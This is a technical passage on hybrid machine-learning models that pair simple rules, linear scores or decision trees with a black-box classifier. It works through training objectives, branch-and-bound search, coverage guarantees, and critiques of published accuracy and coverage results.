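In Wang and Lin's linear hybrid, a weighted score serves as both the simple model and the gate. Write $w \cdot x$ for the score, where $w$ holds the weights, and $\tau_+$ and $\tau_-$ for the upper and lower thresholds:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \text{yes} & \text{if } w \cdot x \ge \tau_+, \\ \text{no} & \text{if } w \cdot x \le \tau_-, \\ \text{black box's prediction} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

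The linear model for the census data has thresholds of 1.98 and 0.70. It predicts more than $50,000 for someone with a score of 2.3 and less for someone with a score of 0.5. AdaBoost makes the prediction for someone with a score of 1.2, which falls between the thresholds. Another model predicts whether readers will find a review of a doctor useful, with thresholds of 0.82 and 0.16. All the words in it have positive weights, but it can still predict that a review is not useful, because a review that contains none of those words scores zero, which is below the lower threshold.

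For any one case, only one of the two thresholds affects the hybrid's answer. This makes the weights easier to fit, even though changing them can move cases among three regions. Suppose the black box predicts "yes". The hybrid also predicts "yes" if the score is above $\tau_+$, where the linear model decides, or between the thresholds, where the black box decides. The hybrid's answer changes only if the score falls to $\tau_-$, so $\tau_-$ is the active threshold. If the black box predicts "no", the active threshold is $\tau_+$ by the same reasoning. The black box's predictions are fixed before training, so each case keeps the same active threshold throughout.

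Write $\tau_n$ for the active threshold of case $n$, and let $y_n$ be $+1$ if the correct label is "yes" and $-1$ if it is "no". Wang and Lin minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} \phi\big(y_n (w \cdot x_n - \tau_n)\big) + \alpha_1 \lVert w \rVert_1 + \alpha_2(\tau_+ - \tau_-).$$

The experiments use the hinge loss, $\phi(z) = \max(0, 1-z)$, a common loss function. It is zero if the score is on the correct side of the threshold by at least 1, and it grows steadily as the score moves towards the wrong side. The $\alpha_1$ term penalises the total size of the weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. The last term penalises the gap in which the black box makes the prediction.

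For example, suppose a person in the census data earns more than $50,000 and has a score of 1.2. If AdaBoost predicts this correctly, the active threshold is 0.70, the score is 0.5 above it, and the loss is 0.5. If AdaBoost predicts a low income, the active threshold is 1.98, the score is 0.78 below it, and the loss is 1.78. The hinge loss changes at the same rate in both cases, so both affect a training step equally. But the second case has more loss to remove, and training can remove it by raising the person's score or by lowering $\tau_+$. Once the score reaches $\tau_+$, the linear model classifies the person correctly in place of AdaBoost.

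The whole expression is convex in the weights and thresholds, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. A method that always moves downhill will therefore approach the minimum from any starting point, without a random search. Wang and Lin ran 5,000 steps of an accelerated gradient method and compared the average training times with those of rule sets, whose search has to evaluate a new model at every step.

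| Dataset | Hybrid rule set | Hybrid linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Census income | 10 min 55 s | 1 min 5 s |
| Juvenile delinquency | 2 min 10 s | 26 s |
| Coupon acceptance | 3 min 25 s | 52 s |
| Police stop-and-frisk | 41 min 50 s | 2 min 32 s |

The linear model is between four and sixteen times faster. Neither method is slow for a single model, but the difference matters when drawing a frontier, which takes many runs with different settings.

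The speed comes from replacing two quantities the owner cares about with others that are easier to minimise. The hinge loss replaces the number of errors, and the gap between the thresholds replaces coverage. The gap measures coverage only roughly, because coverage depends on how many people's scores lie inside it. A narrow gap where many people score can leave more cases to the black box than a wide gap where few do. So although $\theta_2$ in a rule set is an exchange rate between errors and coverage, $\alpha_2$ in a linear hybrid is not, and the owner has to try several values and check the coverage each one produces.

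Wang and Lin found that linear hybrids also generally needed more non-zero weights than rule sets needed conditions. They suggest this is because changing one weight can shift the boundary for the whole dataset, whereas a rule affects only the cases that match it. For their text data they allowed up to 80 weighted words, and few readers would add up 80 numbers to check a prediction.

### Companion Rule Lists

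Each run of these methods produces one hybrid with one level of coverage, so an owner who wants a different level has to train again. The Companion Rule List of Pan and colleagues produces several hybrids from one run, because the user can stop at any point in the list and send every remaining case to the black box. A list of three rules therefore provides hybrids with one, two, and three rules, as well as the black box alone.

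For example, the paper reports the accuracy of each rule in a list trained on the juvenile delinquency survey, measured on the cases that rule decides, along with the black box's accuracy on the same cases. The cost identity then gives the accuracy lost at each stopping point.

| Rules in use | Coverage | Rule's loss on its own cases | Total accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.7% | 0 points | 0 points |
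| 2 | 90.3% | 3.7 points | 0.2 points |
| 3 | 97.1% | 5.5 points | 0.6 points |
| 4 | 99.7% | 19.0 points | 1.1 points |

The fourth rule covers under 3% of the children and accounts for almost half of the total loss. A user who could see these figures would probably stop before it. (The first rule, as printed, can't be right. It applies only to children whom someone has attacked with a weapon, but Wang reports a rule for the same survey that requires the opposite answer and covers 78% of children. The "Yes" in the published list is presumably a misprint for "No".)

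When training starts, nobody knows where a user will stop. Pan and colleagues therefore score a list by the area under its accuracy-coverage curve. Let $C_m$ be the coverage of the first $m$ rules and $A_m$ the accuracy of the hybrid that uses them, with $C_0 = 0$ and $A_0$ the black box's own accuracy. For a list of $M$ rules, the area is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{m=1}^{M} (A_m + A_{m-1})(C_m - C_{m-1}),$$

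and training maximises this area minus a fee $\alpha$ for each rule. If the list covers everyone, the area is the average accuracy over all levels of coverage.

In the paper's opening illustration, the first rule covers 40% of customers and lowers accuracy by 0.2 points. The first two rules cover 70% and lower it by 0.3, and the full list covers everyone and lowers it by 2.8. The average loss over all levels of coverage is 0.58 points, of which 0.47 comes from coverage between 70% and 100%. An owner who already knows that 70% is enough would be better off with a list trained for that level. Optimizing the average might instead select a list that does slightly worse at 70% and much better at full coverage.

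The formula also favors lists that cover everyone. If the black box in this illustration is 80% accurate, the area is about 0.56 for the first two rules and 0.79 for all three. The last rule is by far the least accurate, but it adds 0.23 to the area, far more than the largest penalty per rule that Pan and colleagues tried, which was 0.01.

The search resembles Wang's, with moves suited to an ordered list. It starts with three mined rules. Each of its 50,000 steps adds a rule at a random position, removes one, swaps two, or replaces one with another from the pool. Swapping matters because a case gets its prediction from the first rule it matches, and because the order determines which hybrids the list contains. The temperature at step $n$ is $C_0/\log_2(1+n)$ with $C_0 = 0.001$, so the search is strict from the start. A change that lowers the score by 0.002 has a 14% chance of being accepted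 at the first step and almost none by the last.

The training objective for companion lists counts a rule as correct when it matches the true label, whatever the black box predicts. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes these lists as surrogates designed to approximate a black box, but that description fits a post hoc explainer better.

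One could also train a rule list without the black box and put it in front afterwards. Pan and colleagues tried this with CORELS and Scalable Bayesian Rule Lists (SBRL). With a random forest as the black box, their own lists had the largest area on seven of eight datasets, beating the better of the two alternatives by 0.004 to 0.011, or about half a point to one point of average accuracy. On the eighth, SBRL had the larger area by 0.002.

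That is some evidence for using the black box's predictions when training the rules, but the comparison favours the companion lists. Only they were trained to optimise the area, which was also the measure of success, and memory limits restricted SBRL to one-condition rules on three of the datasets. The experiment can't separate the benefit of knowing the black box's predictions from the benefit of optimising the reported score.

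Pan and colleagues want the person who uses a prediction, not the designer, to choose between the rule and the black box. They showed 154 participants pairs of predictions, with the estimated accuracy of each, and asked which they would choose. About 80% still preferred the rule when it was 4% less accurate than the black box in relative terms, which is 3.4 points if the black box is 85% accurate. At a 5% loss the share fell by about another 20 points, but at least 30% would take the rule even at a 25% loss.

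These answers are rough estimates of $\theta$ and suggest that no single value would suit everyone. Most participants were computer science and business students answering a survey, so patients or defendants with something at stake might well choose differently.

### Coverage that changes from run to run

Both rule-based methods make random choices that depend on a starting number called a seed. Ferry and colleagues tested whether the seed affects how much of the data the rules cover. They ran Hybrid Rule Sets on two datasets, with 20 values of the coverage reward $\theta_2$ that spanned four orders of magnitude, and repeated the runs with different seeds. Coverage should rise with the reward, but it varied so much between runs that the relationship was barely visible. An owner who raised $\theta_2$ to get more readable decisions could therefore get fewer.

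On the census data, coverage also jumped from zero to about half when the reward reached roughly 0.01. Even a perfect search with no randomness can produce such a jump, because a single rule can take over many cases at once. Suppose the penalty for adding a rule is 0.005 and the best available rule covers half the cases without adding errors. Adding the rule improves the objective only if $\theta_2 \times 0.5$ exceeds 0.005, so coverage would go from 0 to 0.5 as $\theta_2$ passed 0.01.

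Companion lists offer several levels of coverage in each run, but Ferry and colleagues trained them with ten seeds on two datasets and found that the available levels also varied between runs. In half of the runs on the COMPAS data, a user who wanted coverage of at least 0.5 would have had to accept about 0.75. In half of the runs on the census data, a user who wanted at least 0.25 would have had to accept 0.5. The extra coverage may reduce accuracy more than the user intended.

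Randomising could produce coverage levels between two stopping points. Pan and colleagues define their curve there by imagining that the next rule is applied to only a random share of the cases it matches. A user could do this in practice and get a coverage of 0.5 on average, but matching that rule would then no longer explain a prediction, as with an opaque gate.

A more practical remedy is to train with many seeds and pick a run with suitable coverage on separate data, but this is slow. Wang and Lin report 42 minutes for a rule set on the stop-and-frisk data. At that rate, ten seeds for each of 20 rewards would take nearly six days on one machine. Ferry and colleagues instead replaced the random search with an exact one, in which the user sets the minimum coverage directly.

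## Can the interpretable part be proved optimal, and which model should be trained first?

A random search can settle on a poor set of rules, and the user can't tell whether a better set exists. HybridCORELS (Ferry and colleagues, preprint 2023, published 2024) finds a rule list that is provably the best its candidate rules can form. It does this by either scoring each possible list or proving that the list can't be the best.

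### How CORELS rules out most lists

HybridCORELS extends CORELS, the algorithm that learned Rudin's three-rule list for predicting arrest. CORELS starts from a pool of candidate rules and looks for the ordered list with the lowest value of

$$\text{error} + \theta_1 \times (\text{number of rules}),$$

where $\theta_1$ is a fee for each rule, as in Wang's objective. Ferry and colleagues used pools of up to 300 rules. These can form about 27 million lists of three rules and more than two trillion lists of five, so scoring them one at a time isn't practical.

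CORELS arranges the lists as a tree that starts from the empty list, and each branch adds one rule to the end. A list's prefix is its rules without the default prediction that follows them. Every list that extends a prefix makes the same mistakes on the cases the prefix covers, because the first matching rule decides each case. If a prefix has already made too many mistakes, the algorithm can discard every list that extends it, a strategy called branch and bound.

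Some mistakes on the remaining cases are unavoidable too. Suppose eight defendants have identical records, and five of them reoffended while three didn't. Any model must make the same prediction for all eight, so it gets at least three wrong. Let $E(r)$ be the number of mistakes that a prefix $r$ makes on the cases it covers, $I(r)$ the number of unavoidable mistakes among the rest, and $|r|$ the number of rules in the prefix. With $N$ training cases, every longer list that begins with $r$ has a value of at least

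$$\frac{E(r)+I(r)}{N} + \theta_1(|r|+1),$$

since a longer list has at least one more rule.

Take 100 defendants and a fee of 0.01. The best list so far has three rules and makes 13 mistakes, for a value of 0.16. CORELS now considers lists that start with a rule that covers 40 defendants and gets 11 of them wrong. Among the other 60, four mistakes are unavoidable. Longer lists that begin with this rule therefore have a value of at least

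$$\frac{11+4}{100} + 2 \times 0.01 = 0.17.$$

That is worse than 0.16, so CORELS discards them all. With 300 candidate rules, this one comparison eliminates 299 lists of two rules, about 89,000 of three and 26 million of four. If the rule had made only eight mistakes, the bound would have been 0.14 and CORELS would have had to keep searching. Without the unavoidable mistakes, the bound for the original rule would be only 0.13, too low to discard these lists.

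CORELS also keeps only the most accurate ordering of each set of rules. A set covers the same cases in any order, so the rules added after it apply to the same remaining cases.

### Minimum coverage as a hard constraint

CORELS ends each rule list with a default prediction. HybridCORELS instead sends the remaining cases to a black box, and the user sets the minimum share of cases that the rules must cover. If the minimum is 0.7, the search accepts a list as its new best only if the rules cover at least 70% of the training cases. It still extends lists that cover less, because further rules could bring them up to the minimum. The bound needs no change, since it holds for every extension of a prefix, including those with enough coverage.

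The objective keeps a tiny reward for coverage, which only breaks ties. With 1,000 training cases, the reward is at most 0.0005, half the penalty for one error, so higher coverage can never make up for an extra error.

This gives the owner control that the random searches did not. To draw a frontier, Ferry and colleagues ran the search at twelve minimum coverage levels, from 0.1 to 0.975. The guarantee applies to the training data, but coverage on new cases depends only on how often people match the rules, which is easy to estimate from a large sample. In an experiment with three datasets, test coverage was very close to training coverage and barely changed between random splits.

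### Black box first or rules first

HybridCORELS has two versions, which differ in the order of training. HybridCORELS-Post starts with a trained black box and then searches for rules, as do the methods of Wang, of Wang and Lin, and of Pan and colleagues. HybridCORELS-Pre finds the rules first and then trains the black box.

When the black box comes first, the search knows which training cases it gets wrong. Let $B(r)$ be the number of mistakes it makes on the cases that the prefix leaves to it. Apart from the tie-breaking term, the objective is

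$$\frac{E(r)+B(r)}{N} + \theta_1 |r|.$$

When the rules are trained first, $B(r)$ is unknown, so the search uses $I(r)$ instead. This effectively assumes that the black box trained later will make only unavoidable mistakes.

Whether a rule is worth adding can depend on which of the two objectives is used. Suppose there are 1,000 training cases and the penalty for adding a rule is 0.001, equivalent to one error. A rule covers 100 cases and gets 10 wrong. An existing black box gets 15 of them wrong, two of which are unavoidable. If the black box is trained first, the rule removes five errors and adds a penalty equal to one, so it is worth adding. If the rules are trained first, the search counts only the two unavoidable errors for the black box on these cases. The rule then appears to add eight errors plus the penalty, so the search will use it only if it is needed for coverage.

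The objective of the rules-first search therefore doesn't reward covering more cases than the minimum requires. Ferry and colleagues noticed that the coverage of its lists stayed very close to the minimum, and took this as evidence that coverage and accuracy conflict. But the objective would produce much the same pattern even if the rules were better than any real black box, because it compares them with a nearly perfect black box.

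How much the training order affects the choice of rules depends on how well the black box fits its training data. A large forest may memorise nearly all of the data and make only the unavoidable mistakes, in which case $B(r)$ equals $I(r)$ and both versions search for the same list. If the black box is trained first, rules can correct its mistakes, but only those that appear in the data used to choose the rules.

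Rules-first training can also go wrong if the search for rules ignores the cases they don't cover. Ferry and colleagues tried a variant that minimises the rules' error rate on the cases they cover, without counting the unavoidable mistakes among the rest. They compared it with HybridCORELS-Pre on one split of a Texas employment dataset, at a coverage of about 0.8.

| | HybridCORELS-Pre | Variant that ignores the remaining cases |
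|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the hybrid | 73.7% | 71.7% |
| Accuracy of the black box on its own cases | 71.9% | 60.4% |

If all these figures come from the test data, the variant's rules are about 0.3 points more accurate than the other rules on the cases they cover. The black box's accuracy falls by 11.5 points on the fifth of cases it handles, because the rules improve their own accuracy by passing it the people whose records don't determine the answer.

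### What the certificate covers

For HybridCORELS-Post, a completed search proves that no list that uses the same candidate rules and covers enough of the training data would give a lower objective value with this black box. The proof doesn't cover rules outside that pool. Ferry and colleagues mined rules of one or two conditions, added the opposites of some, and kept the 300 that matched the most cases, so a useful rule with three conditions could not be selected.

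The proof for HybridCORELS-Pre is weaker because it concerns the training error the hybrid would have if the black box made only unavoidable mistakes. The finished hybrid is provably optimal only if the black box is that good. Neither proof covers accuracy on new cases.

The proof also requires the search to finish. Ferry and colleagues limited each search to an hour of computing time and 8 GB of memory. A search that reaches either limit returns the best list it has found, without proof that the list is optimal. Their method matched or beat the random searches in almost every comparison, which they attribute to optimality, but they don't report how many searches finished. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* notes that CORELS can handle hundreds of thousands of cases but only a small number of features, because the number of possible rules grows exponentially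 with the number of features.

The bound also assumes that the black box can't distinguish cases that look identical to the rules. If the rules use only age bands and the black box uses exact ages, the black box may correctly separate two people whom the bound treats as inseparable, and the search could then discard the best hybrid. Wang's model of medical appeals would violate this assumption, because its neural network used a week of activity that wasn't available to the rules. The fix is to count a mistake as unavoidable only when the cases match on all of the black box's inputs.

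The published pseudocode also mistakenly applies the bound for longer lists to the prefix itself. In the earlier example, a two-rule list with 13 mistakes has a value of 0.15 and should replace the current best at 0.16. If all 13 are in the prefix or unavoidable, its bound is 0.16, so the procedure discards the list before scoring it. As printed, the procedure could return a list up to one fee worse than the best. Scoring each prefix before applying the bound corrects this, and the released software may already do so.

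### Letting the black box specialise

Training the rules first has the advantage that the black box can then be specialized for the cases the rules don't cover. Training it on those cases alone would be risky when the rules cover most of the data, because few cases would remain. Ferry and colleagues instead train it on all the data and give each uncovered case $e^{\alpha}$ times the weight of a covered one. At $\alpha = 0$ all cases count equally. A mistake on an uncovered case counts 2.72 times as much as one on a covered case at $\alpha = 1$, and 7.39 times as much at $\alpha = 2$.

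With 1,000 training cases and a coverage of 0.95, the 50 uncovered cases have 5% of the total weight at $\alpha = 0$. Their share rises to about 13% at $\alpha = 1$, 28% at $\alpha = 2$, and 99.9% at $\alpha = 10$, so at $\alpha = 10$ the black box is in effect learning from those 50 cases alone.

Specialisation adds a term to the cost identity. If the black box's error rate on its own cases changes from $u$ to $u'$, then

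$$\text{accuracy lost} = C(e_s-e_c) + (1-C)(u'-u).$$

A successful specialisation makes the added term negative and can offset part of the loss on the covered cases.

To measure the effect, Ferry and colleagues used data on reoffending, income and employment. They learned rules at five minimum coverage levels between 0.25 and 0.95, then trained three types of black box with values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 10. They repeated everything on five random splits. They report detailed results for AdaBoost and say that the other two types showed the same trends.

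At low coverage, specialisation changed little, because the uncovered cases already made up most of the data. From medium to high coverage, it always helped if $\alpha$ was well chosen. At very high coverage, too large an $\alpha$ could hurt, as it did on the income data, where the black box overfitted the few uncovered cases. With AdaBoost, $\alpha = 2$ improved test accuracy in 93.33% of experiments, the highest share for any setting. Overall, values of 1 and 2 did best, and Ferry and colleagues used 1 in their later comparisons.

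The largest gain was 2.27 percentage points, on the employment data with a minimum coverage of 0.95. That gain applies only to the roughly 5% of cases left to the black box, so the whole hybrid improved by about 0.11 points, or about 46 more correct predictions in a test set of some 40,700 people. Those predictions might matter a great deal to the people concerned, but specialising the black box can't recover much accuracy when the rules classify nearly everyone.

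Rules-first training also requires being able to train a new black box. A hospital that has bought a finished system, or can see only its predictions, has to keep that system fixed and train the rules afterward.

### Why the two are hard to train together

Ideally an algorithm would choose the rules and the black box together, so that each could adapt to the other. Mozannar and Sontag show how much this could help with an example of two groups, in which a joint method leaves the larger group to the expert and fits the classifier to the smaller one.

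Both versions of HybridCORELS are feasible because scoring a list requires only counting. The black box's predictions are either already known or assumed to be nearly perfect. In a joint search, each list would need its own black box, trained for the cases the list doesn't cover. At one second per black box, training them for all 27 million lists of three rules would take about 310 days. Branch and bound could eliminate some lists, but a safe bound would have to assume a nearly perfect black box, which would often make it too weak to help.

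The alternative is to express both models in a single optimisation problem, which Ferry and colleagues leave as an open challenge. Both of their versions let the user choose any type of black box and any training program, but a single optimisation problem would remove that freedom.

### From lists to trees

In *Partially Interpretable Models with Guarantees on Coverage and Accuracy*, Frost, Lipton and colleagues (2024) also put a short decision list in front of a black box, and look for guarantees on both the hybrid's coverage and its accuracy. They compare it with decision trees that send the cases in their weak leaves to the black box. Schwartz and colleagues study such trees in detail and offer three ways to build them.

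PI-Branches is the exact method. It adapts Branches, an existing search algorithm for decision trees, to minimise

$$\text{error} + \lambda \times (\text{share of cases deferred}) + \gamma \times (\text{number of leaves}),$$

where $\lambda$ is the charge for deferring a case, as before, and $\gamma$ is a fee for each leaf. Its basic bound is simple. Splitting a group of cases adds a leaf and so costs at least $\gamma$, even if every prediction afterwards is correct. If the group already costs no more than $\gamma$ as a single leaf, splitting it can't help.

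For example, with 1,000 training cases, $\gamma = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, a group of 60 cases might have 14 errors under its majority label and five under the black box. Deferring the group gives a penalty of $5 + 60 \times 0.05 = 8$, or 0.008 when divided by the 1,000 training cases. This is below $\gamma$, so the search defers the group and explores no further splits.

CART-and-convert replaces the exact search for the tree with CART, the standard algorithm, which grows a tree one split at a time without using the black box. A second step then decides which leaves to defer. This step checks each leaf separately if deferral carries a penalty, but it becomes a knapsack problem if the number of deferred cases is limited, because deferring a leaf uses up some of the limit and avoids some number of errors.

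Suppose at most 50 cases can be deferred. Deferring leaf A uses 30 cases and avoids nine errors, leaf B uses 25 and avoids seven, and leaf C uses 25 and avoids six. The best choice is B and C, which avoids 13 errors. A penalty per deferred case would never lead to that choice, because A avoids more errors per case than B or C and would be deferred before them. Trees usually have few enough leaves to find the best choice exactly, and the result is optimal on the training data for that tree. This exact method is only slightly better than using a penalty, and the difference is even smaller in deeper trees.

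PI-CART also grows the tree one split at a time, but takes the black box into account. Ordinary CART prefers splits that produce groups in which most cases have the same label. PI-CART also gives credit for a mixed group if the black box can tell its cases apart. It imagines a prediction that assigns probabilities $p_0$ and $p_1$ to the two labels and $p_\bot$ to deferring. A case with label $y$ then costs

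$$-\log\big(p_y + p_\bot\,\mathbb{1}[\text{black box predicts } y]\big) + \lambda\,p_\bot,$$

and a group's score is the lowest average cost that any such probabilities can achieve.

A mixed group gets credit for deferral exactly when the black box's true positive rate in that group exceeds its false positive rate by more than $\lambda$. If the black box predicts "yes" for 90 of 100 positive cases and 20 of 100 negative ones, the difference is 0.7, so the group gets credit at any $\lambda$ below 0.7. PI-CART takes no more computation than CART, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best tree.

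### How much a better tree could gain

Schwartz and colleagues prove a limit on how far CART-and-convert can fall behind the best possible hybrid tree. Let $R$ be the error rate of the chosen tree if it never defers, and $R^*$ the lowest error rate of any allowed tree that never defers. For trade-offs between error and deferral that a charge for deferral can reach, or mixtures of them, the gap in error rate is at most

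$$R(1-2R^*) + \delta + \rho.$$

Here $\delta$ measures how far the second step falls short of the best choice of leaves, and $\rho$ measures how unevenly the black box's mistakes are spread. If the black box is wrong on 5% of cases in one half of the data and 15% in the other, that division has a value of $0.5 \times (0.15-0.10) = 0.025$. In the theorem, $\rho$ is the largest such value for any division that an allowed tree could make.

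The proof is short when $\delta$ and $\rho$ are zero. Let $z$ be the black box's error rate plus the penalty $\lambda$. The converted tree can always defer nothing, for a loss of $R$, or everything, for a loss of $z$, so its loss is at most the smaller of $R$ and $z$. A majority label is wrong on at most half the cases in its leaf, so deferring the leaf, at a loss of $z$ per case, leaves at least $2z$ times its original loss. For $z$ below one half, the best tree's loss is therefore at least $2zR^*$. The gap between these two bounds is largest at $z = R$, where it equals $R - 2RR^*$.

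If CART has found the best tree that never defers, the gap can be as large as 12.5 points in the worst case, an error rate of 25%, and 10.5 points at an error rate of 15%. Schwartz and colleagues use the theorem to explain why their three algorithms perform alike, but a limit this loose would also allow large differences. They leave estimating $\rho$ on real data for future work.

### Does exact search help on real data?

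Schwartz and colleagues compared the algorithms on 20 small and medium-sized datasets, with a maximum depth of 10 and 20 values of $\lambda$. PI-Branches ran out of memory on the two largest datasets, which have only 8,124 and 10,459 cases. It proved its tree optimal at every value of $\lambda$ on 13 of the remaining 18 datasets, and at three to seven of the 20 values on the other five.

They also set aside three artificial problems designed so that no single feature predicts the label well. A method that chooses one split at a time therefore has little information for choosing each split, which gives exact search a clear advantage. On one of these problems, average accuracy over all levels of coverage was 100% for PI-Branches and 94.1% for CART-and-convert. The table gives average accuracies, in per cent, on the other 15 datasets.

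| | PI-Branches | CART-and-convert | PI-CART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all levels of coverage | 85.39 | 84.84 | 85.44 |
| Coverage of at least 0.25 | 86.08 | 85.35 | 85.15 |
| Coverage of at least 0.50 | 85.36 | 85.14 | 84.62 |
| Coverage of at least 0.75 | 84.13 | 83.93 | 83.01 |

(CART can use either of two measures of how mixed a group is. The figures are for the Gini index, and those for entropy are nearly the same.)

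PI-CART has the highest score in the top row and the lowest in the other three. For the top row, each method's best model at each level of coverage is chosen using the test data, which favours a method that produces a varied set of models. For the other rows, models are chosen by their training accuracy, as an owner would have to do.

The gaps on individual datasets reach 10.9 points, but they come from small test sets and don't consistently favour one method. The largest is on sonar readings, where 10.9 points is about seven of the 63 test cases. Each dataset was split only once, so chance could account for much of these gaps.

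Another comparison scores each model on the quantity it was trained to minimise, which is error plus a penalty for deferral. PI-Branches beat CART-and-convert by 0.46 points on the training data, as an exact search should, but was 0.34 points worse on the test data. In this experiment, the exact search therefore had no practical benefit outside the artificial problems.

According to the survey on combinatorial optimisation, several studies found that exact search raised the test accuracy of ordinary decision trees by a few percentage points. Hybrids may gain less because they can defer to the black box on leaves that a cruder method gets wrong.

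Schwartz and colleagues constructed a dataset where knowing about the black box helps. A yes-or-no feature divides the cases in half. The black box is always right in one half and guesses at random in the other, so its accuracy is 75%. The feature doesn't help predict the label, and 25% of the labels are random exceptions that a tree can't predict. Without a split on this feature, a hybrid tree's expected accuracy can't exceed 75%, whichever cases it defers. With the split, the tree can defer the half where the black box is perfect and reach up to 87.5%. PI-CART and PI-Branches found the split and clearly outperformed CART-and-convert. Schwartz and colleagues say they have not yet found a real dataset where this advantage appears.

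The choice between lists and trees also seems to matter little. Frost and colleagues compared one model of each kind, the largest whose validation error was within half a point of the black box's. Their lists did better, but the two models could differ in coverage. Schwartz and colleagues compared lists and trees at equal coverage on 13 datasets, with ten random splits of each. Trees were ahead by 0.6 to 1.0 points on average, depending on how they were grown. Nearly all of that lead came from small datasets with large margins of error, and on the three largest datasets no difference exceeded 0.4 points.

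### Trees that identify birds

Schwartz and colleagues also tried a harder task, identifying 200 species of bird from photographs. A tree that tested individual pixels would be useless to a reader, so they started from a concept bottleneck model, in which one neural network estimates human concepts such as the colour of the bill and a second, smaller network predicts the species from them. They replaced the second network, which has about 60,000 parameters, with a decision tree on 112 concepts. The tree applies at most eight tests to each bird and defers uncertain cases to a large network that works directly from the pixels.

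The tree's first four questions, about the bill, upperparts and breast, have the same answers for two kingfishers. The next question is whether the back is grey. If the answer is no, the tree goes on to correctly identify a green kingfisher. If the answer is yes, two more questions lead to a leaf that defers to the pixel network, which correctly identifies a belted kingfisher.

The hybrid matched the accuracy of the original concept model while the tree decided 57% of the birds. This isn't free coverage, because the hybrid would have to match the pixel network alone, and concept models tend to be less accurate than unconstrained networks. The explanation also covers only what happens after a neural network has estimated the concepts. If the network wrongly classifies a bird's back as grey, the bird will follow the wrong path through the tree, and a reader can't tell from the tree why the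 network made that error.

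## How many cases can simple models take over without losing accuracy?

On tables of data, a few rules can often take over most cases with no measurable loss of accuracy. The published share of such cases is about 60% to 90% for juvenile delinquency, credit default and reoffending, and near 70% for income and employment. For hospital readmission it is only 26%, and on some datasets accuracy fell steadily as rules took over more cases. Some of the higher figures come from small test sets or from tasks where one answer is right most of the time, and both make it easier to get a high figure.

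### The first measurements

Wang measured free coverage on four tabular datasets and one set of short texts. She kept a fifth of each dataset for testing and trained three black boxes on the rest of each tabular dataset. She fitted many Hybrid Rule Sets around each black box, varying the penalty for adding a rule and the reward for coverage. The table gives the largest coverage at which a hybrid was as accurate as its black box.

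| Dataset | Cases | Random forest | AdaBoost | XGBoost | Rules used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juvenile delinquency | 4,023 | 82% | 61% | 78% | 1–2 |
| Credit card default | 30,000 | 91% | 89% | 90% | 3–4 |
| Reoffending after prison | 11,645 | 82% | 79% | 65% | 1–2 |
| Readmission of diabetes patients | 100,000 | 10% | 26% | 20% | 4–5 |

For text, the models classified 1,000 Yelp reviews as positive or negative. The black box was an LSTM, a neural network that processes words in order, and simple models could take over 43% of cases without lowering accuracy.

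The juvenile data come from a survey that asked children about violence around them. One hybrid has a single rule, which covers 78% of the children. It predicts no delinquency for any child who doesn't answer "yes" to three questions: whether anyone has attacked the child with a weapon, whether the child's friends have hit or threatened people for no reason, and whether those friends have broken into a vehicle or building to steal. The hybrids' accuracy stayed almost flat up to about 70% coverage. Beyond that, they needed many more rules and their accuracy dropped quickly, to about the level of ordinary interpretable models.

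The share of cases that simple models can take over without losing accuracy depends on the black box they are replacing, and some of these black boxes were poor choices. On the reoffending data, AdaBoost was 69% accurate and XGBoost 74%. Rules could replace AdaBoost on 79% of cases without losing accuracy, but an owner who wanted accuracy would have picked XGBoost, which rules could replace on only 65%.

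### Picking the best result on the test data

Wang scored all her hybrids on the test data and reported the highest coverage any of them reached without losing accuracy on that data. As with the census hybrids, this favours models that happened to do well on the test set, so the reported coverage is probably too high.

How much this matters depends on the size of the test set. The juvenile test set has about 805 children. If a hybrid and its black box disagreed about 40 of them, chance alone would move the difference between their error counts by about six children ($\sqrt{40} \approx 6.3$), or 0.8 percentage points. A hybrid that is really 0.8 points worse would have roughly a one in six chance of appearing at least as accurate as the black box. The chance that at least one hybrid appears so is higher when the comparison includes several like this.

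The diabetes test set has 20,000 patients. If the two models disagreed on the same share of them, chance would move the difference in accuracy by only 0.16 points. Chance is therefore a serious problem for the juvenile survey and for the Yelp reviews, which have a test set of 200, but a minor one for credit default and diabetes.

Pan and colleagues avoided it for their own method. They chose the penalty per rule on the training data and averaged the results over five test sets. The first rule of their juvenile list, which covers 83.7% of the children at no loss, agrees with the upper end of Wang's range. (They were less careful with the two rival methods, CORELS and SBRL, whose settings they chose by test accuracy. This error favours the rivals, so it can't explain why the companion lists usually came out ahead.)

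### What a constant guess would score

If 86% of children commit no offence, a model that predicts "no" for everyone is 86% accurate. A rule that gives the usual answer can then cover many cases without losing accuracy, as long as the black box gives the same answer in those cases. One should therefore check how much more accurate the black box is than a constant guess before taking high coverage without lost accuracy as evidence that simple rules predict well.

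Wang gives no class balances, but the list that Pan and colleagues print for the juvenile survey makes it possible to work one out. Its four rules predict "no", "yes", "no" and "yes", and together they cover nearly every child. Multiplying each rule's coverage by the share of its children who did not offend gives

$$0.837 \times 0.933 + 0.066 \times 0.340 + 0.068 \times 0.618 + 0.026 \times 0.476 \approx 0.86.$$

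The black boxes in Wang's experiment are 90% or 91% accurate, only four or five percentage points better than always guessing the same outcome. The first rule covers 83.7% of the children and always predicts "no" for them, which is right as often as the black box's predictions. The black box's whole advantage comes from the remaining 16%, among whom the two outcomes are almost equally common.

For the other datasets, the counts in the public files give the comparison below. (The diabetes figure treats any readmission as a "yes". Counting only readmissions within 30 days would make a constant guess 89% accurate, which is hard to square with black boxes that score 64%.)

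| Dataset | Constant guess | Best black box | Advantage | Free coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card default | 78% | 82% | 4 points | 89–91% |
| Juvenile delinquency | 86% | 91% | 5 points | 61–82% |
| Readmission of diabetes patients | 54% | 64% | 10 points | 10–26% |
| Yelp sentiment | 50% | 76% | 26 points | 43% |

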